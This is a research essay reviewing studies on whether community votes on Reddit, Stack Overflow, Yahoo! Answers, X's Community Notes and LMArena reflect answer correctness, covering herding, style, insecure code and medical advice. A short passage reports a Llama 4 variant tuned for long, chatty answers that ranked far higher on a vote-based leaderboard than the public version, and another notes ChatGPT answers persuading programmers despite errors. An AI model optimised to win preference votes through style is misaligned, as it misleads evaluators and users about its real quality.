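In 68% of pairs, most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score, where chance would give 50%. The figure was close to 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other was in the bottom half. When two images had similar scores, the scores were a poor guide to which one players preferred. Scores matched players' preferences better in small subreddits than in large ones. One possible reason is that posts without early votes disappear from view sooner in busy subreddits, but eight subreddits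 are too few to be sure.

The 68% figure probably understates how well the scores reflect taste. Players often disagreed, and a 26 to 24 split among 50 people is weak evidence of which image most people prefer. On the pairs with the most agreement, Reddit's scores matched the majority about 75% of the time. Many players also came from a subreddit about web games and judged images months or years after Reddit users had voted on them.

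The results resemble those of an earlier experiment in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran eight copies of an online music market, each showing listeners songs ranked by previous downloads. The songs that people liked best without that information rarely came last, and the ones they liked least rarely came first. The ranking of songs in between was largely unpredictable. This roughly fits the urn model if large differences in quality usually overcome early luck and small ones don't.

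*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) tries to estimate the quality of answers from the voting records of 120 Stack Exchange communities. Its model estimates how likely an answer would be to get an upvote if it were at the top of the page with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes. The model gives more weight to an upvote on a low-placed answer than to one on the top answer, and more weight to a vote against the majority than to one that follows it. If two answers have three upvotes each but one was always below the other, the model rates the lower one as better.

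To check the results, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, rate how helpful each answer was. In the eight communities they reported in detail, the raw scores put two answers in the same order as GPT-4o only about 53% to 59% of the time, ignoring ties. With the biases removed, agreement was 57% to 63%. It rose in seven of the eight communities, but not by much. It is unclear whether the remaining disagreement comes from the votes or from GPT-4o, which rated helpfulness rather than correctness and could see readers' comments on each answer.

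### Reputation and bought votes

An author's standing on the site can also attract votes, an effect called reputation bias. Dev and colleagues estimated it using the popularity of the questions an author had answered before. Answering a much-viewed question earns more reputation than answering an obscure one equally well, so part of a member's reputation is unrelated to ability. They found that total reputation points had only a small effect on votes. Gold badges, the site's rarest awards, had a larger effect, 1.6 to 2.2 times the estimate from ordinary regression.

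Reputation can be a useful guide to expertise. On MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, members' standing on the site and in their profession both correlated with how good others found their contributions. But readers can't tell how much of an author's reputation comes from skill rather than from answering popular questions. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) examines the same concern in online organizations whose members vote on proposals, because voters there can see who wrote a proposal, how that person voted and the running tally.

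Paid voting campaigns can exploit these effects cheaply. In the urn model, if a company buys three votes for a new answer, that answer starts with four votes to its rival's one and finishes ahead 15 times out of 16, even though every later vote is genuine and the answers are equally good. Aral warned that marketers and political operatives could inflate ratings in this way. Glenski and Tim Weninger randomly upvoted or downvoted new Reddit posts for five months in 2013 and 2014, and called for countermeasures against "social engineering strategies", as Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reported. In the experiment with the 101,281 comments, readers tended to undo unfair downvotes, so buying upvotes should work better than buying downvotes against a competitor.

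### Biased votes and wrong answers

These studies show that votes are biased, but most do not test whether the favored answer was wrong. Stack Exchange's voting data contain no independent record of correctness. Players of *GuessTheKarma* chose between pictures, for which there is no correct choice. Even the study that asked workers to pick the "most correct" English answer had no expert judgment to compare their choices with.

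With two answers, bias can affect whether the top one is correct only when exactly one of them is. In the earlier example, where each answer is correct 60% of the time, voters who picked the correct answer in 80% of those cases put a correct answer on top 74.4% of the time overall. If the biases reduced that 80% to 65%, the 74.4% would fall to 67.2%. That loss is real but much smaller than the lopsided scores might suggest. The biases could even help, as visible votes seemed to in the experiment with short courses.

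How well votes track correctness depends heavily on who posts first. If the first reply to a medical question is a confident guess, it gets the early votes and the high position, and a doctor who replies the next day starts with fewer votes and a lower position. Defenders of voting can point out that experts often post first.

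## The view that votes reward helpfulness and style

On this view, voters reward clarity, completeness, length, a friendly or confident tone and a good fit with the asker's situation, so votes could be a good measure of those qualities rather than of correctness. Suppose two Stack Overflow members answer a question with the same working command. One posts only the command. The other also explains each option, warns about a common mistake and uses the asker's own file names. The longer answer will probably get more votes wherever it appears on the page, and it deserves them, but it isn't more correct.

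This view would explain why people who judge answers separately often like the same ones, which luck and page position can't explain. The workers who chose between answers about English largely agreed once the researchers averaged over position. But they could have agreed because they recognized correct answers or because they all liked good writing. To tell which, we need to know why readers prefer an answer and how they respond to well-written answers that are wrong.

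### Why askers picked a best answer

Much of the evidence on readers' reasons comes from Yahoo! Answers, a general question-and-answer site where askers could choose a best answer or leave the choice to a community vote. Many askers who chose for themselves added a comment. For *Best-answer selection criteria in a social Q&A site*, Kim, Oh and Oh (2007) read 1,200 of these comments, of which only 465 gave a specific reason. Content, which includes accuracy and detail, was the reason in 17% of cases. Socio-emotional value, which includes agreement, warmth and support, was the reason in 33%, and it mattered most when people had asked for opinions or suggestions.

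Askers' reasons for choosing a best answer depend heavily on the topic. Kim and Oh (2009), in *Users' relevance criteria for evaluating answers in a social Q and A site*, found 23 criteria in 2,140 comments from December 2007. Askers often gave socio-emotional reasons in discussion categories, but more often mentioned content in subject categories and usefulness in self-help categories. The "best answer" label therefore means something different on a question about a breakup than on one about chemistry. Even on medical questions, people want more than facts. *The place of health information and socio-emotional support in social questioning* covers the support and advice that librarians, nurses and users valued in the site's health answers.

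These comments probably exaggerate the importance of kindness, because they also served as public thank-you notes, and someone thanking a stranger is more likely to mention warmth than to confirm that a formula was right. The comments explain askers' choices, not votes.

Kim (2010), in *Questioners' credibility judgments of answers in a social question and answer site*, interviewed 36 askers about their most recent questions. Nine had judged answers by their logic and nine by whether they could verify them. Eight had looked at the answerer's profile, seven at spelling and grammar, and six at layout. One asker cited word choice, saying a doctor "will never use the word 'crazy'". Only five mentioned accuracy itself, perhaps because askers seldom know already which answer is accurate.

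These askers treated style as evidence of correctness, rather than just enjoying good prose. Twelve of the 36 said they had also looked for confirmation elsewhere, including 10 of the 23 who had asked for information rather than conversation. Kim warns that people tend to overstate how much they check.

Kim describes earlier research on 1.2 million Yahoo! Answers questions, in which length was the best predictor across topics of which answer the asker would choose. A model using only length could distinguish best answers from others about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer answers have room for more detail and caveats, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake.

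### Best answers on four sites

*Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites* (Shachaf, 2010) compared answers on Yahoo! Answers, Askville (run by Amazon), WikiAnswers and the Wikipedia Reference Desk. Pnina Shachaf, who later published as Pnina Fichman, sampled 1,522 questions with their answers and assessed whether the answers were accurate, complete and verifiable (gave a link or reference). On the two sites that had best answers, Shachaf assessed both the best answer alone and all the answers to a question together, so their accuracy can be compared.

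| Site | What was assessed | Accurate | Complete | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | Best answer | 37% | 60% | 9% |
| Yahoo! Answers | All answers together | 32% | 75% | 25% |
| Askville | Best answer | 50% | 82% | 39% |
| Askville | All answers together | 47% | 84% | 43% |
| Wikipedia Reference Desk | All answers together | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| WikiAnswers | All answers together | 53% | 77% | 6% |

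On Yahoo! Answers, all the answers to a question taken together were significantly more complete and verifiable than the best answer alone, but not more accurate. These gains came from pooling several people's answers, not from voting, though people sometimes cite the result as a finding about crowds in general. Shachaf suggests that pooling didn't improve accuracy because a page with one right answer and two wrong ones confuses the reader.

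Shachaf didn't compare the best answers with typical rejected ones, which is the useful comparison for judging how well people choose. The best answers were slightly more accurate than the pooled ones on both sites, but neither difference was significant. However, the test used 100 answers per group, even though Yahoo! Answers supplied 497 answered questions. With 497 per group, the same percentages give a p-value of about 0.10 instead of 0.45, so a small real gain is possible.

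The 37% also doesn't mean that 63% of best answers were wrong, because many people used Yahoo! Answers for conversation, and a reply to a request for opinions can't be accurate in the ordinary sense. Still, the site with the most users had the lowest accuracy of the four. Shachaf (2011), in *A Comparative Assessment of Answer Quality on Four Question Answering Sites*, attributes differences in quality between such sites to their communities and technology.

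### Helpful notes that misreport their sources

Community Notes, a more recent system, asks people directly about helpfulness. Users of the social network X write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if it is rated "helpful" under a formula that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The guidelines list clear writing, good sources and neutral language among the reasons to rate a note helpful, and incorrect information among the reasons not to, so raters who reward clear writing are following the instructions.

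In *Beyond the Crowd* (October 2025), Wu, Fu and colleagues tested how well these ratings track accuracy on health topics. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to check 634 notes with the status "helpful" and 634 with the status "not helpful". The model first checked whether the cited sources were relevant to the post and, if they were, whether the note represented them faithfully. The researchers call this second check correctness.

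About a quarter of the 634 helpful notes failed a check, 68 for relevance and another 89 for correctness. Two human experts reviewed the 89 and agreed on why each had failed. Some notes made claims that the sources didn't support, some distorted the source or quoted it selectively, and others drew a broader conclusion than the evidence allowed.

The ratings still carried a good deal of information about accuracy. About 75% of the helpful notes passed both checks, against 44% of the unhelpful ones. If we draw one note at random from each group and exactly one passes, it is the helpful note 79% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect if raters ignored accuracy. This isn't sorting accuracy in the usual sense, because the two notes usually concern different posts. It also excludes the 88% of health notes that never got enough ratings to receive either status.

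The figure of a quarter is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 saw only one passage of roughly 400 words from each cited page, so it could have failed a note that relied on another part of the page. A note can also cite the wrong page and still be true. For example, one note responded to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note failed because it cited a general association page about heart disease that didn't mention COVID vaccines. The association may well never have issued such a warning, in which case a note denying it would be right but badly sourced. Conversely, a note that accurately repeats an unreliable source would pass.

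Wu and colleagues checked the model against human judgment by showing three graduate students 100 of its relevance decisions and 100 of its correctness decisions. A majority of the students accepted all 100 relevance decisions and 99 of the correctness decisions. But the students read the model's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than verdicts reached without it would have been. The researchers call the exercise a sanity check.

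The researchers conclude that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This may be true, but the study didn't measure fluency, so we don't know whether the 89 faulty notes were better written than the rest. Raters who never opened the links, or who already believed a note's conclusion, would have made the same mistakes with clumsy notes. The study is good evidence that people rate notes as helpful without checking the sources, but weaker evidence that style is the reason.

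### Programmers and well-written errors

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, come closer to testing the effect of style. They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Two of the researchers checked the answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other online sources, and found at least one error in 52% of them. Their standard was strict, since a single misused term counted as an error.

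They then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow on eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. The researchers gave both answers the same fonts and code formatting and showed them in random order. Participants could run the code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow, and completed about five questions on average in the 20 minutes they had.

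The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked the errors in its answers 39% of the time. The reasons they gave for preferring an incorrect answer included that it was comprehensive and well expressed. In an analysis of another 2,000 questions, ChatGPT wrote more formally and with less negative emotion than the human answerers. Kabir and colleagues also cite earlier research on Stack Overflow that linked positive sentiment to upvotes and negative sentiment to downvotes.

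If the human answers were all correct and readers split evenly when both answers were correct, readers who caught every error would prefer ChatGPT half the time on the three questions it got right, or about 19% of the time overall. Readers who ignored correctness and had no preference for either style would prefer it 50% of the time. The participants preferred it 35% of the time, about halfway between these two rates. They noticed many of the errors, and their ratings favored the human answers overall, but good writing seems to have persuaded them in a fair number of cases.

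The sample is very small: twelve people judged about five questions each, and those roughly 60 choices leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if we treat every choice as independent. The setting also differs from ordinary voting in ways that could push the result either way. Participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, which most voters don't do as deliberately, but some Stack Overflow voters have already tried the answer on their own problem and know that it works.

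The 52% error rate is of little use for judging current models. The result about readers should stay relevant longer, since it concerns how people respond to fluent wrong answers, whoever wrote them. Readers might even overlook a larger share of errors now if those that remain are harder to spot, though this study can't show whether they do.

### Votes between AI answers

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collects preferences like these on a large scale. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from the votes. Visitors see no score and don't know which company made which answer, so herding and reputation matter much less than on Stack Overflow, but style can still matter a great deal.

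A case from April 2025 suggests that style can strongly affect votes. Meta reached second place in a community-voted ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, whose answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. The public version later ranked far lower. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to style.

The site's operators have tried to remove such effects statistically. Their approach extends a standard model of paired contests, in which each AI model has a strength and the gap in strength determines how often one beats the other. In simplified form, with a and b for the strengths of models A and B, and d for how much longer A's answer is,

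log-odds that the visitor prefers A = (a − b) + w × d

The operators estimate w, the advantage of extra length, from the votes, and they can add similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. Without the length advantage, the log-odds would be 0.11, and A would win about 53% of the time.

The adjustment can remove too much. If A's answers are longer because they cover a case that B overlooks, readers had a good reason to prefer them, but the formula treats that reason as bias. It can also remove too little, because it corrects only for features that a program can count, and a confident tone is harder to count than bullet points. We still can't tell from the adjusted votes which answers were correct.

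### When good writing is a fair cue

Defenders of votes can reply that style is often a reasonable guide to correctness, because people who know a subject tend to explain it more clearly, and people who take care over spelling may take care over facts. *Predictors of high-quality answers*, a study of 1,600 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers, found that positive votes, presentation, completeness and accuracy were strongly associated with high-quality answers, while length was only weakly associated. This fits the reply, but "high quality" in the study is broader than correctness and may partly depend on good presentation.

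We can work out how much such a cue is worth. Take a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and voters who can't judge the content at all. They choose the better-written answer and toss a coin if both are equally well written. If r is the share of correct answers that are well written and f is the share of incorrect ones, their sorting accuracy is

50% + (r − f)/2

Some voters know nothing about the subject and judge answers only by how well they are written. If 70% of correct answers are well written but only 50% of incorrect ones are, these voters sort 60% of answers correctly, assuming equal numbers of each. Adding more such voters doesn't help, since they all judge by the same thing. Writing quality is no guide to correctness if incorrect answers are as well written as correct ones, and it misleads voters if incorrect answers are better written.

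*The Best Answers?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2012) studied paid posters on Baidu Zhidao, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In a typical case, someone asks how to lose weight, and the "best answer" gives sensible advice about diet and exercise before recommending a particular product. The posters wrote long, relevant answers and waited for other people to reply before picking a best answer, so that the choice looked genuine. The number of likes didn't help distinguish these answers from honest ones, because the posters could click the button themselves.

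Language models make style a weaker sign of correctness, even when no one intends to deceive. When good prose took effort, it was some evidence that the writer had taken care with the content. Now a person who doesn't understand a question can post a clear, polite, well-organized reply in seconds. If most correct and incorrect answers are equally polished, the formula gives 50%. Where voters rely on style, votes from the years when people wrote their own answers may therefore be a better guide to correctness than recent ones.

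Testing the reply would require ratings of correctness and style for the same answers, along with their votes. *Quality of health answers in social Q&A* comes close to this. Forty librarians, 40 nurses and 40 Yahoo! Answers users rated a total of 400 health answers on ten criteria, including accuracy, completeness, readability and politeness. If the study also had vote scores for each answer and several answers to every question, a researcher could compare pairs that the nurses found equally accurate. If the more readable answer still got more votes, voters would be rewarding style for its own sake. Pairs in which the less accurate answer was better written would be the most revealing, because voters would have to choose between accuracy and style.

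An experiment would be more conclusive. An editor could write plain and polished versions of the same answer, with the same claims, and a site could show each visitor one at random. Any difference in votes would come from the writing. The nurses should judge accuracy from the plain version only, since good prose might sway them too.

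## Whether voters can tell a correct answer in programming and medicine

Programming and medicine both have standards of correctness independent of votes, but voters can check programming answers more easily. A programmer can paste an answer into a project and see within a minute whether the error message goes away, but someone reading a skin-care forum can't find out whether a stranger's rash is eczema or a fungal infection. Comparing the two fields can therefore test the prediction that votes are most accurate where readers can check the answers.

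The evidence is less direct than a test of this prediction requires. Most of the researchers who had experts or software check answers were looking for dangerous advice, and they compared scores only in passing or not at all. Several checked only popular answers. Measuring sorting accuracy requires at least two checked answers to the same question. Only one of the studies below has them, and it examines the answer the asker accepted, not the one voters preferred.

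### Code that works but isn't safe

Insecure code is hard for voters to spot because it usually does what the asker wanted. For example, an app may refuse to connect to a server because the server's certificate, which proves its identity, fails a check. One common fix on Stack Overflow replaces the check with code that accepts every certificate. The app then works, but anyone who can intercept the traffic can pose as the server and collect passwords with no sign visible to the programmer.

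Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, collected Stack Overflow answers with Java code that calls security libraries. The 25,855 pieces of code were too many to read, so they read only the 8,690 that software matched to at least one similar piece. They counted an answer as insecure if any of its code broke one of their security rules, for example by accepting all certificates, writing a secret key into the program or using an encryption method that attackers can break. They classified 785 answers as secure and 644 (45%) as insecure.

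Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones an average of 5. The researchers concluded that users can't rely on votes to find secure code. They also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the answers by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It found no sign of a difference (p = 0.97). With groups of this size, that result means a randomly drawn insecure answer outscored a secure one almost exactly 50% of the time, counting ties as half, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. A few very popular insecure answers must have pulled up the average, so the averages don't show that voters generally prefer insecure code.

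Insecure answers were also in threads with more views, about 37,000 on average against about 19,000 for secure ones. Per thousand views, insecure answers scored roughly 0.4 points and secure ones 0.3, a much smaller gap than the raw scores of 14 and 5.

| Type of code | Share of answers that were insecure | Average score, secure | Average score, insecure | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
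| Secure connections (SSL/TLS) | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hashing (fingerprints of data) | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones in every category, but the difference was statistically significant only for random numbers, where an insecure answer outscored a secure one about 79% of the time. That category has only about 30 answers, and the insecure ones were in threads with 55 times as many views. The p-value was 0.04, and with five categories, chance alone would produce at least one that low nearly one time in five.

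The comparison behind the 50% pools answers to different questions, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately voters sort answers. These data don't show how often readers who had a choice voted for the safer answer.

All three views of voting can explain the result. People who defend votes as a guide to correctness would expect them to fail here, since readers can't see the flaw. The researchers' explanation is closer to the helpfulness view. They say the insecure fix for certificate errors is short and makes the error go away, while the secure one takes more code and understanding. They also point out that insecure answers were somewhat older and had more time to collect votes, though the age difference was negligible. We would expect an even split if most voters judged only whether the code worked.

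Comments could warn later voters about such flaws, but they rarely did in the largest group of insecure copies, 32 near-identical answers about secure connections. One answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, six others had at least one comment about the vulnerability, and the remaining 25 had no mention of it. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32.

### Whether acceptance or reputation helps

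Acceptance did not indicate whether an answer was secure. Askers had accepted 536 of the 1,429 answers, and 239 of those (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. This is unsurprising, because an asker can try a fix and see that it works without learning whether an attacker could exploit it.

By these figures, high reputation was a weak sign of better answers. Stack Overflow gives members with at least 20,000 points extra privileges and calls them trusted users. In the sample, 71 of their 208 answers (34%) were insecure, compared with 47% of everyone else's, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Fischer and colleagues nevertheless present the 34% as a failure of the reputation system.

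The same paper's introduction gives a different count for trusted users, 26 insecure answers out of 72. That is 36%, almost the same share, but with so few answers the gap could easily be chance. Among all the answerers, those who wrote secure answers had a higher reputation, and the difference was statistically significant but negligible in size. One Android expert with 17,700 points, among the top 2% of members on the site, had posted nine insecure code snippets, apparently without realizing it.

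### Android answers and the apps that copied them

Felix Fischer had worked on a similar study two years earlier, in which the scores differed slightly in the opposite direction. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, collected all the security-related code from Stack Overflow posts about Android. Two reviewers labelled each of the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 420 snippets (31%) insecure, counting only clearly vulnerable code.

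Secure answers had an average score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4. The insecure ones again had more views, about 8,100 against 4,300, so they got about half as many points per view. This suggests that Android readers mildly preferred secure code, whereas the Java study found no preference in ranks and a higher average score for insecure code. The results could differ because the Java study covered only code that people had posted more than once, and repeated code tends to be popular. Neither study compared answers on the same page.

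Insecure answers with a security warning in the comments had a higher average score (15.5) than those without one (6.2). The researchers suggest that readers care more about whether code works than whether it is safe. Popularity could also lead to warnings, since an answer with more readers is more likely to have one who spots the flaw. Both averages are above the 4.4 for insecure answers as a whole, so they must cover a different set of answers, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

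The study is best known for finding insecure Stack Overflow code in Android apps. The researchers searched 1.3 million free apps and found at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 of them, about 15%. One snippet, which disables certificate checks, appeared in 180,388 apps, although commenters had warned about it.

This doesn't show that voters misled programmers, because most of the copied code matched code in questions rather than answers. Insecure code for secure connections that appeared in a question was found in 182,659 apps, compared with 22,040 for code that appeared in an answer. People who ask for help often post the code they are having trouble with, and votes on the answers can't stop anyone from copying it. The researchers also acknowledge that programmers and Stack Overflow members might both have copied some of the code from another source.

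Among insecure answers, score was at most weakly related to copying. The quarter that apps copied most had an average score of 7.2, compared with 6.4 for the quarter they copied least.

### Flaws in highly voted C++ code

If votes tracked security, answers with very high scores should rarely contain flaws. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) reviewed C++ code that at least one project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, had taken from Stack Overflow. The code came from 1,325 answers with an average score above 82 and about 95,000 views each. The reviewers grouped identical copies, read one piece from each of the 2,056 groups, and confirmed 99 as vulnerable, about 5%.

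That is far below the 45% in the Java study, but the samples differed. The Java sample consisted entirely of security code, where errors are easy to make, while most C++ answers deal with ordinary tasks such as reading a file, so the lower figure should not be credited to the voters. To test whether high scores indicate correctness, the C++ study would also have needed to check low-scoring answers. At most, its result is a rough estimate of how often top answers are correct, since it used answers that programmers had reused rather than the highest-voted answer to each question.

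The count of 99 is also uncertain, because the three main reviewers agreed little before they discussed the cases (kappa 0.26). All three had taken a graduate course in secure C++ programming, and one worked as a professional penetration tester. A professor and 12 graduate students then reviewed the disputed code and decided by majority vote. If trained reviewers looking for flaws disagree this much, a voter who came to fix a bug has little chance of noticing a security flaw.

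Some programming errors are easier to notice. According to Verdi and colleagues, a 2018 study by Tianyi Zhang and others found that about 31% of the code it analyzed might misuse a call to a standard programming library in a way that could crash the program or tie up memory and files it no longer needs. Voters can easily notice a crash on the first run, but tied-up memory or files may cause problems only after a program has been running for days, long after the programmer has upvoted the answer. The 31% therefore includes both errors that voters could catch and errors that they probably can't.

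### Answers that go out of date

A programming answer that was correct when people voted on it can become wrong as languages and libraries change. A vote from 2010 still counts as much toward the score as one from last week.

In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for answers with comments containing words such as "obsolete" or "deprecated". They found 52,177, and about three quarters of a random sample they checked by hand were obsolete. In 58.4% of cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already obsolete when its author posted it.

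The 58.4% figure probably overstates the share of obsolete answers that were already obsolete when posted, because the study could include only answers that someone had complained about. People who follow the topic read new answers and are likely to notice outdated advice. When an answer goes out of date years later, most of its readers arrive from a search engine and may not know enough to complain.

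Comments pointing out that an answer was obsolete rarely led to a correction. In a hand-checked sample of 669 obsolete answers, someone updated the answer in 20.5% of cases and added a new one in 6.3%. These changes took 118 days on average. Askers had accepted 44.1% of all the answers with such comments, and the researchers found no case in which the asker later accepted a newer answer instead.

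The researchers also searched for answers citing internet standards that have since been replaced. They found 10,793 such answers, and people had updated only 611 (about 6%) to the new standard.

About 64% of the obsolete answers in the hand-checked sample still worked for people using an older version of the software, and the researchers advise against deleting them. The score doesn't show whether a reader is one of these people or needs the current version, for which the answer may fail.

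The researchers didn't analyze scores, but arithmetic shows why voting is slow to replace an outdated answer. Suppose an answer has 300 votes when it goes out of date, and someone then posts a correct one. If the new answer gains two votes a month and the old one none, the new answer takes twelve and a half years to catch up. Position bias would lengthen that time. Downvotes on the old answer would shorten it, though fewer members can cast downvotes than upvotes.

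Edits sometimes fix an answer without changing its votes. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) describes C++ code from January 2013 that had three security weaknesses. The code was still unchanged in December 2018, when an earlier research team collected its data and correctly labelled the code insecure. By July 2020, someone had fixed two of the three weaknesses.

Such cases led Jallow and Bugiel to repeat six earlier security studies with newer data, and the results of four changed. In one of these, on C and C++, the original team had found that 69% of the flawed code had never been revised. With data from 2022, the figure was 80.6%. Part of the increase may come from the checking software, because Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version to show what the study would have found if it had started later.

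The two studies whose results held up, including the one on Android apps, both concerned Java encryption code. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that flaws in such code persist because only specialists can spot and fix them. If so, a shortage of specialists would also explain why votes don't separate secure code from insecure code.

They also counted how often a warning on Stack Overflow was accompanied by a repair. About 3.1 million posts had a comment on a security issue, but only about 98,000 of them, or 3%, also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The real share is higher, because most people who edit code leave the description blank. Still, the count is consistent with the finding in the study of obsolete answers that most warnings stay in the comments, where readers may miss them, while the answer keeps its score.

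### Choosing the better of two answers

The flaws discussed so far are ones that a person trying the code wouldn't notice. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary programming questions in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*. They tested whether askers favor answers by men and found no sign that they do. To check how well askers choose, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the better of two answers to the same question.

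The workers had jobs related to information technology and saw the text without scores, author names or the acceptance mark. About ten people judged each question and stated how confident they were, and the answer with the highest total confidence was taken as the workers' choice. After removing workers who failed a test question or always chose the same option, the researchers had results for 184 questions. The asker had accepted the workers' choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The margin of error is about seven points, so askers clearly did better than guessing.

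This result measures how accurately askers sort answers by accepting one. Voters often agree with askers, so they might do about as well, but the study didn't test them. The raters also chose the "best" answer, which isn't necessarily the most correct one.

It is hard to say how good the askers' choices were, because the raters disagreed so much. Their alpha was 0.30, which means that two of them picked the same answer about 65% of the time. Two quite different situations would produce these numbers:

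- Every question has a better answer, and each rater finds it about 77% of the time. The raters' pooled verdict would then be right about 97% of the time, and a 66% match would mean that askers chose the better answer about 67% of the time.
- Only 30% of questions have a clearly better answer, which every rater recognizes, and on the rest people choose at random between two equally good ones. Askers who never missed a real difference would then match the raters 65% of the time.

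The 66% could therefore mean that askers are wrong on a third of questions, or that they are never wrong when it matters. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Amendola and colleagues lean toward the second reading and describe the task as ambiguous, since many questions have several valid answers.

When the asker and the raters disagree, the asker may be right, because the asker could try both fixes. The asker would prefer a clumsy-looking answer that works, though the raters would reject it. The researchers also tested language models on the task, and the best, the small model Llama 3 8B, matched the raters 76% of the time. This doesn't show that it judges better than the askers, because the figure covers only the 104 questions on which it chose the same answer in three separate runs, and those were probably easier. It also judged from the text alone, so it may share the raters' taste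 in writing.

### Skin problems on Reddit

Medical voters can seldom test an answer, so most judge whether a diagnosis sounds right, perhaps because they once had a similar rash.

Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (*Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2023) studied 300 posts in which people uploaded a photo of a skin problem to one of two subreddits and asked what it was. For each post, they found the highest-voted comment that named a diagnosis. Three board-certified dermatologists then looked at the photo, the poster's description and the comment, gave their own diagnosis and rated the comment.

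The comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy, a little above the middle of the scale, and 3.30 for appropriateness. They averaged 2.33 for being misleading or potentially dangerous, where a higher score is worse. In 31% of posts, the comment named a condition that none of the three dermatologists had suggested.

That 31% may be less bad than it sounds, because the dermatologists often disagreed with each other. All three gave the same diagnosis in only 52.3% of the 300 posts. If two of them agreed in each of the other 143 posts, a dermatologist picked at random would have matched neither colleague in 16% of all posts. If all three differed in each of those 143, the figure would be 48%. The commenters' 31% lies within this range, so photos and a few lines of history may be too little to diagnose from. The comparison slightly favors the commenters, who had three chances to match someone,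 while a dermatologist had only two.

Two features of the study probably made the comments look better than they were. First, the dermatologists saw the comment while making their own diagnosis, which could have biased them toward agreeing with it. The researchers admit this but argue that the dermatologists had little reason to trust a stranger on Reddit. Second, at least one frequent commenter was a dermatologist whose credentials the moderators had checked.

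However, the researchers also looked for the highest-voted comment with a diagnosis, so they would have passed over a more popular comment that only advised seeing a dermatologist. That advice would have been the best reply to many of these posts, since the dermatologists recommended it in 88.6% of their assessments. If voters often put such comments first, the study underestimates them.

All of this is top-answer accuracy. The dermatologists didn't rate the lower-voted comments, so we can't know whether voters improved on a random choice.

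In the same study, top comments had almost the same average accuracy in the subreddit SkinCareAddiction (3.25), which had about 1.5 million members, as in DermatologyQuestions (3.32), which had about 22,000. This is only weak evidence that larger crowds are no better at finding the right diagnosis. Membership is a rough guide to how many people voted on a given comment, and the smaller subreddit attracts more people with medical training. The researchers also collected posts differently, by keyword search in one subreddit and from the list of currently popular posts in the other.

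### Accurate posts that leave out the danger

Medical advice can be true and still leave out what a patient most needs to know. Siuda and Matuszewski (2026), in *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, studied Hyperreal, the largest Polish forum for people who use drugs. They used software to sort about 159,000 health-related posts into 21 topics, picked 25 varied posts, and asked four psychiatrists to rate them on 13 questions.

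The posts averaged 3.55 out of 5 for accuracy, 1.99 for covering differences in dosage, and 1.95 for encouraging readers to see a specialist. One post, which the psychiatrists rated highly for accuracy, warned correctly that combining oxycodone with other strong opioids greatly increases sedation, but it didn't include the dose at which this becomes dangerous.

The researchers chose the posts for variety and didn't look at any votes, so the study measures neither top-answer accuracy nor sorting accuracy. It still helps in judging how votes could go wrong in medicine. Omissions are hard for voters to see for the same reason as security holes in code. A reader who knows that a statement is true may upvote it, but only someone who already knows the safe dose will notice that it is missing. An incomplete answer could rank first even if votes perfectly tracked the truth of each statement.

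### Whether laypeople and doctors agree

Voters on health forums are mostly laypeople, so it matters whether laypeople can tell good medical information from bad when they try. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) asked eight British doctors and nine people without medical training to rate discussions about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. The lay raters had diabetes or had children of the age when most catch chickenpox. The 25 discussions came from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient.

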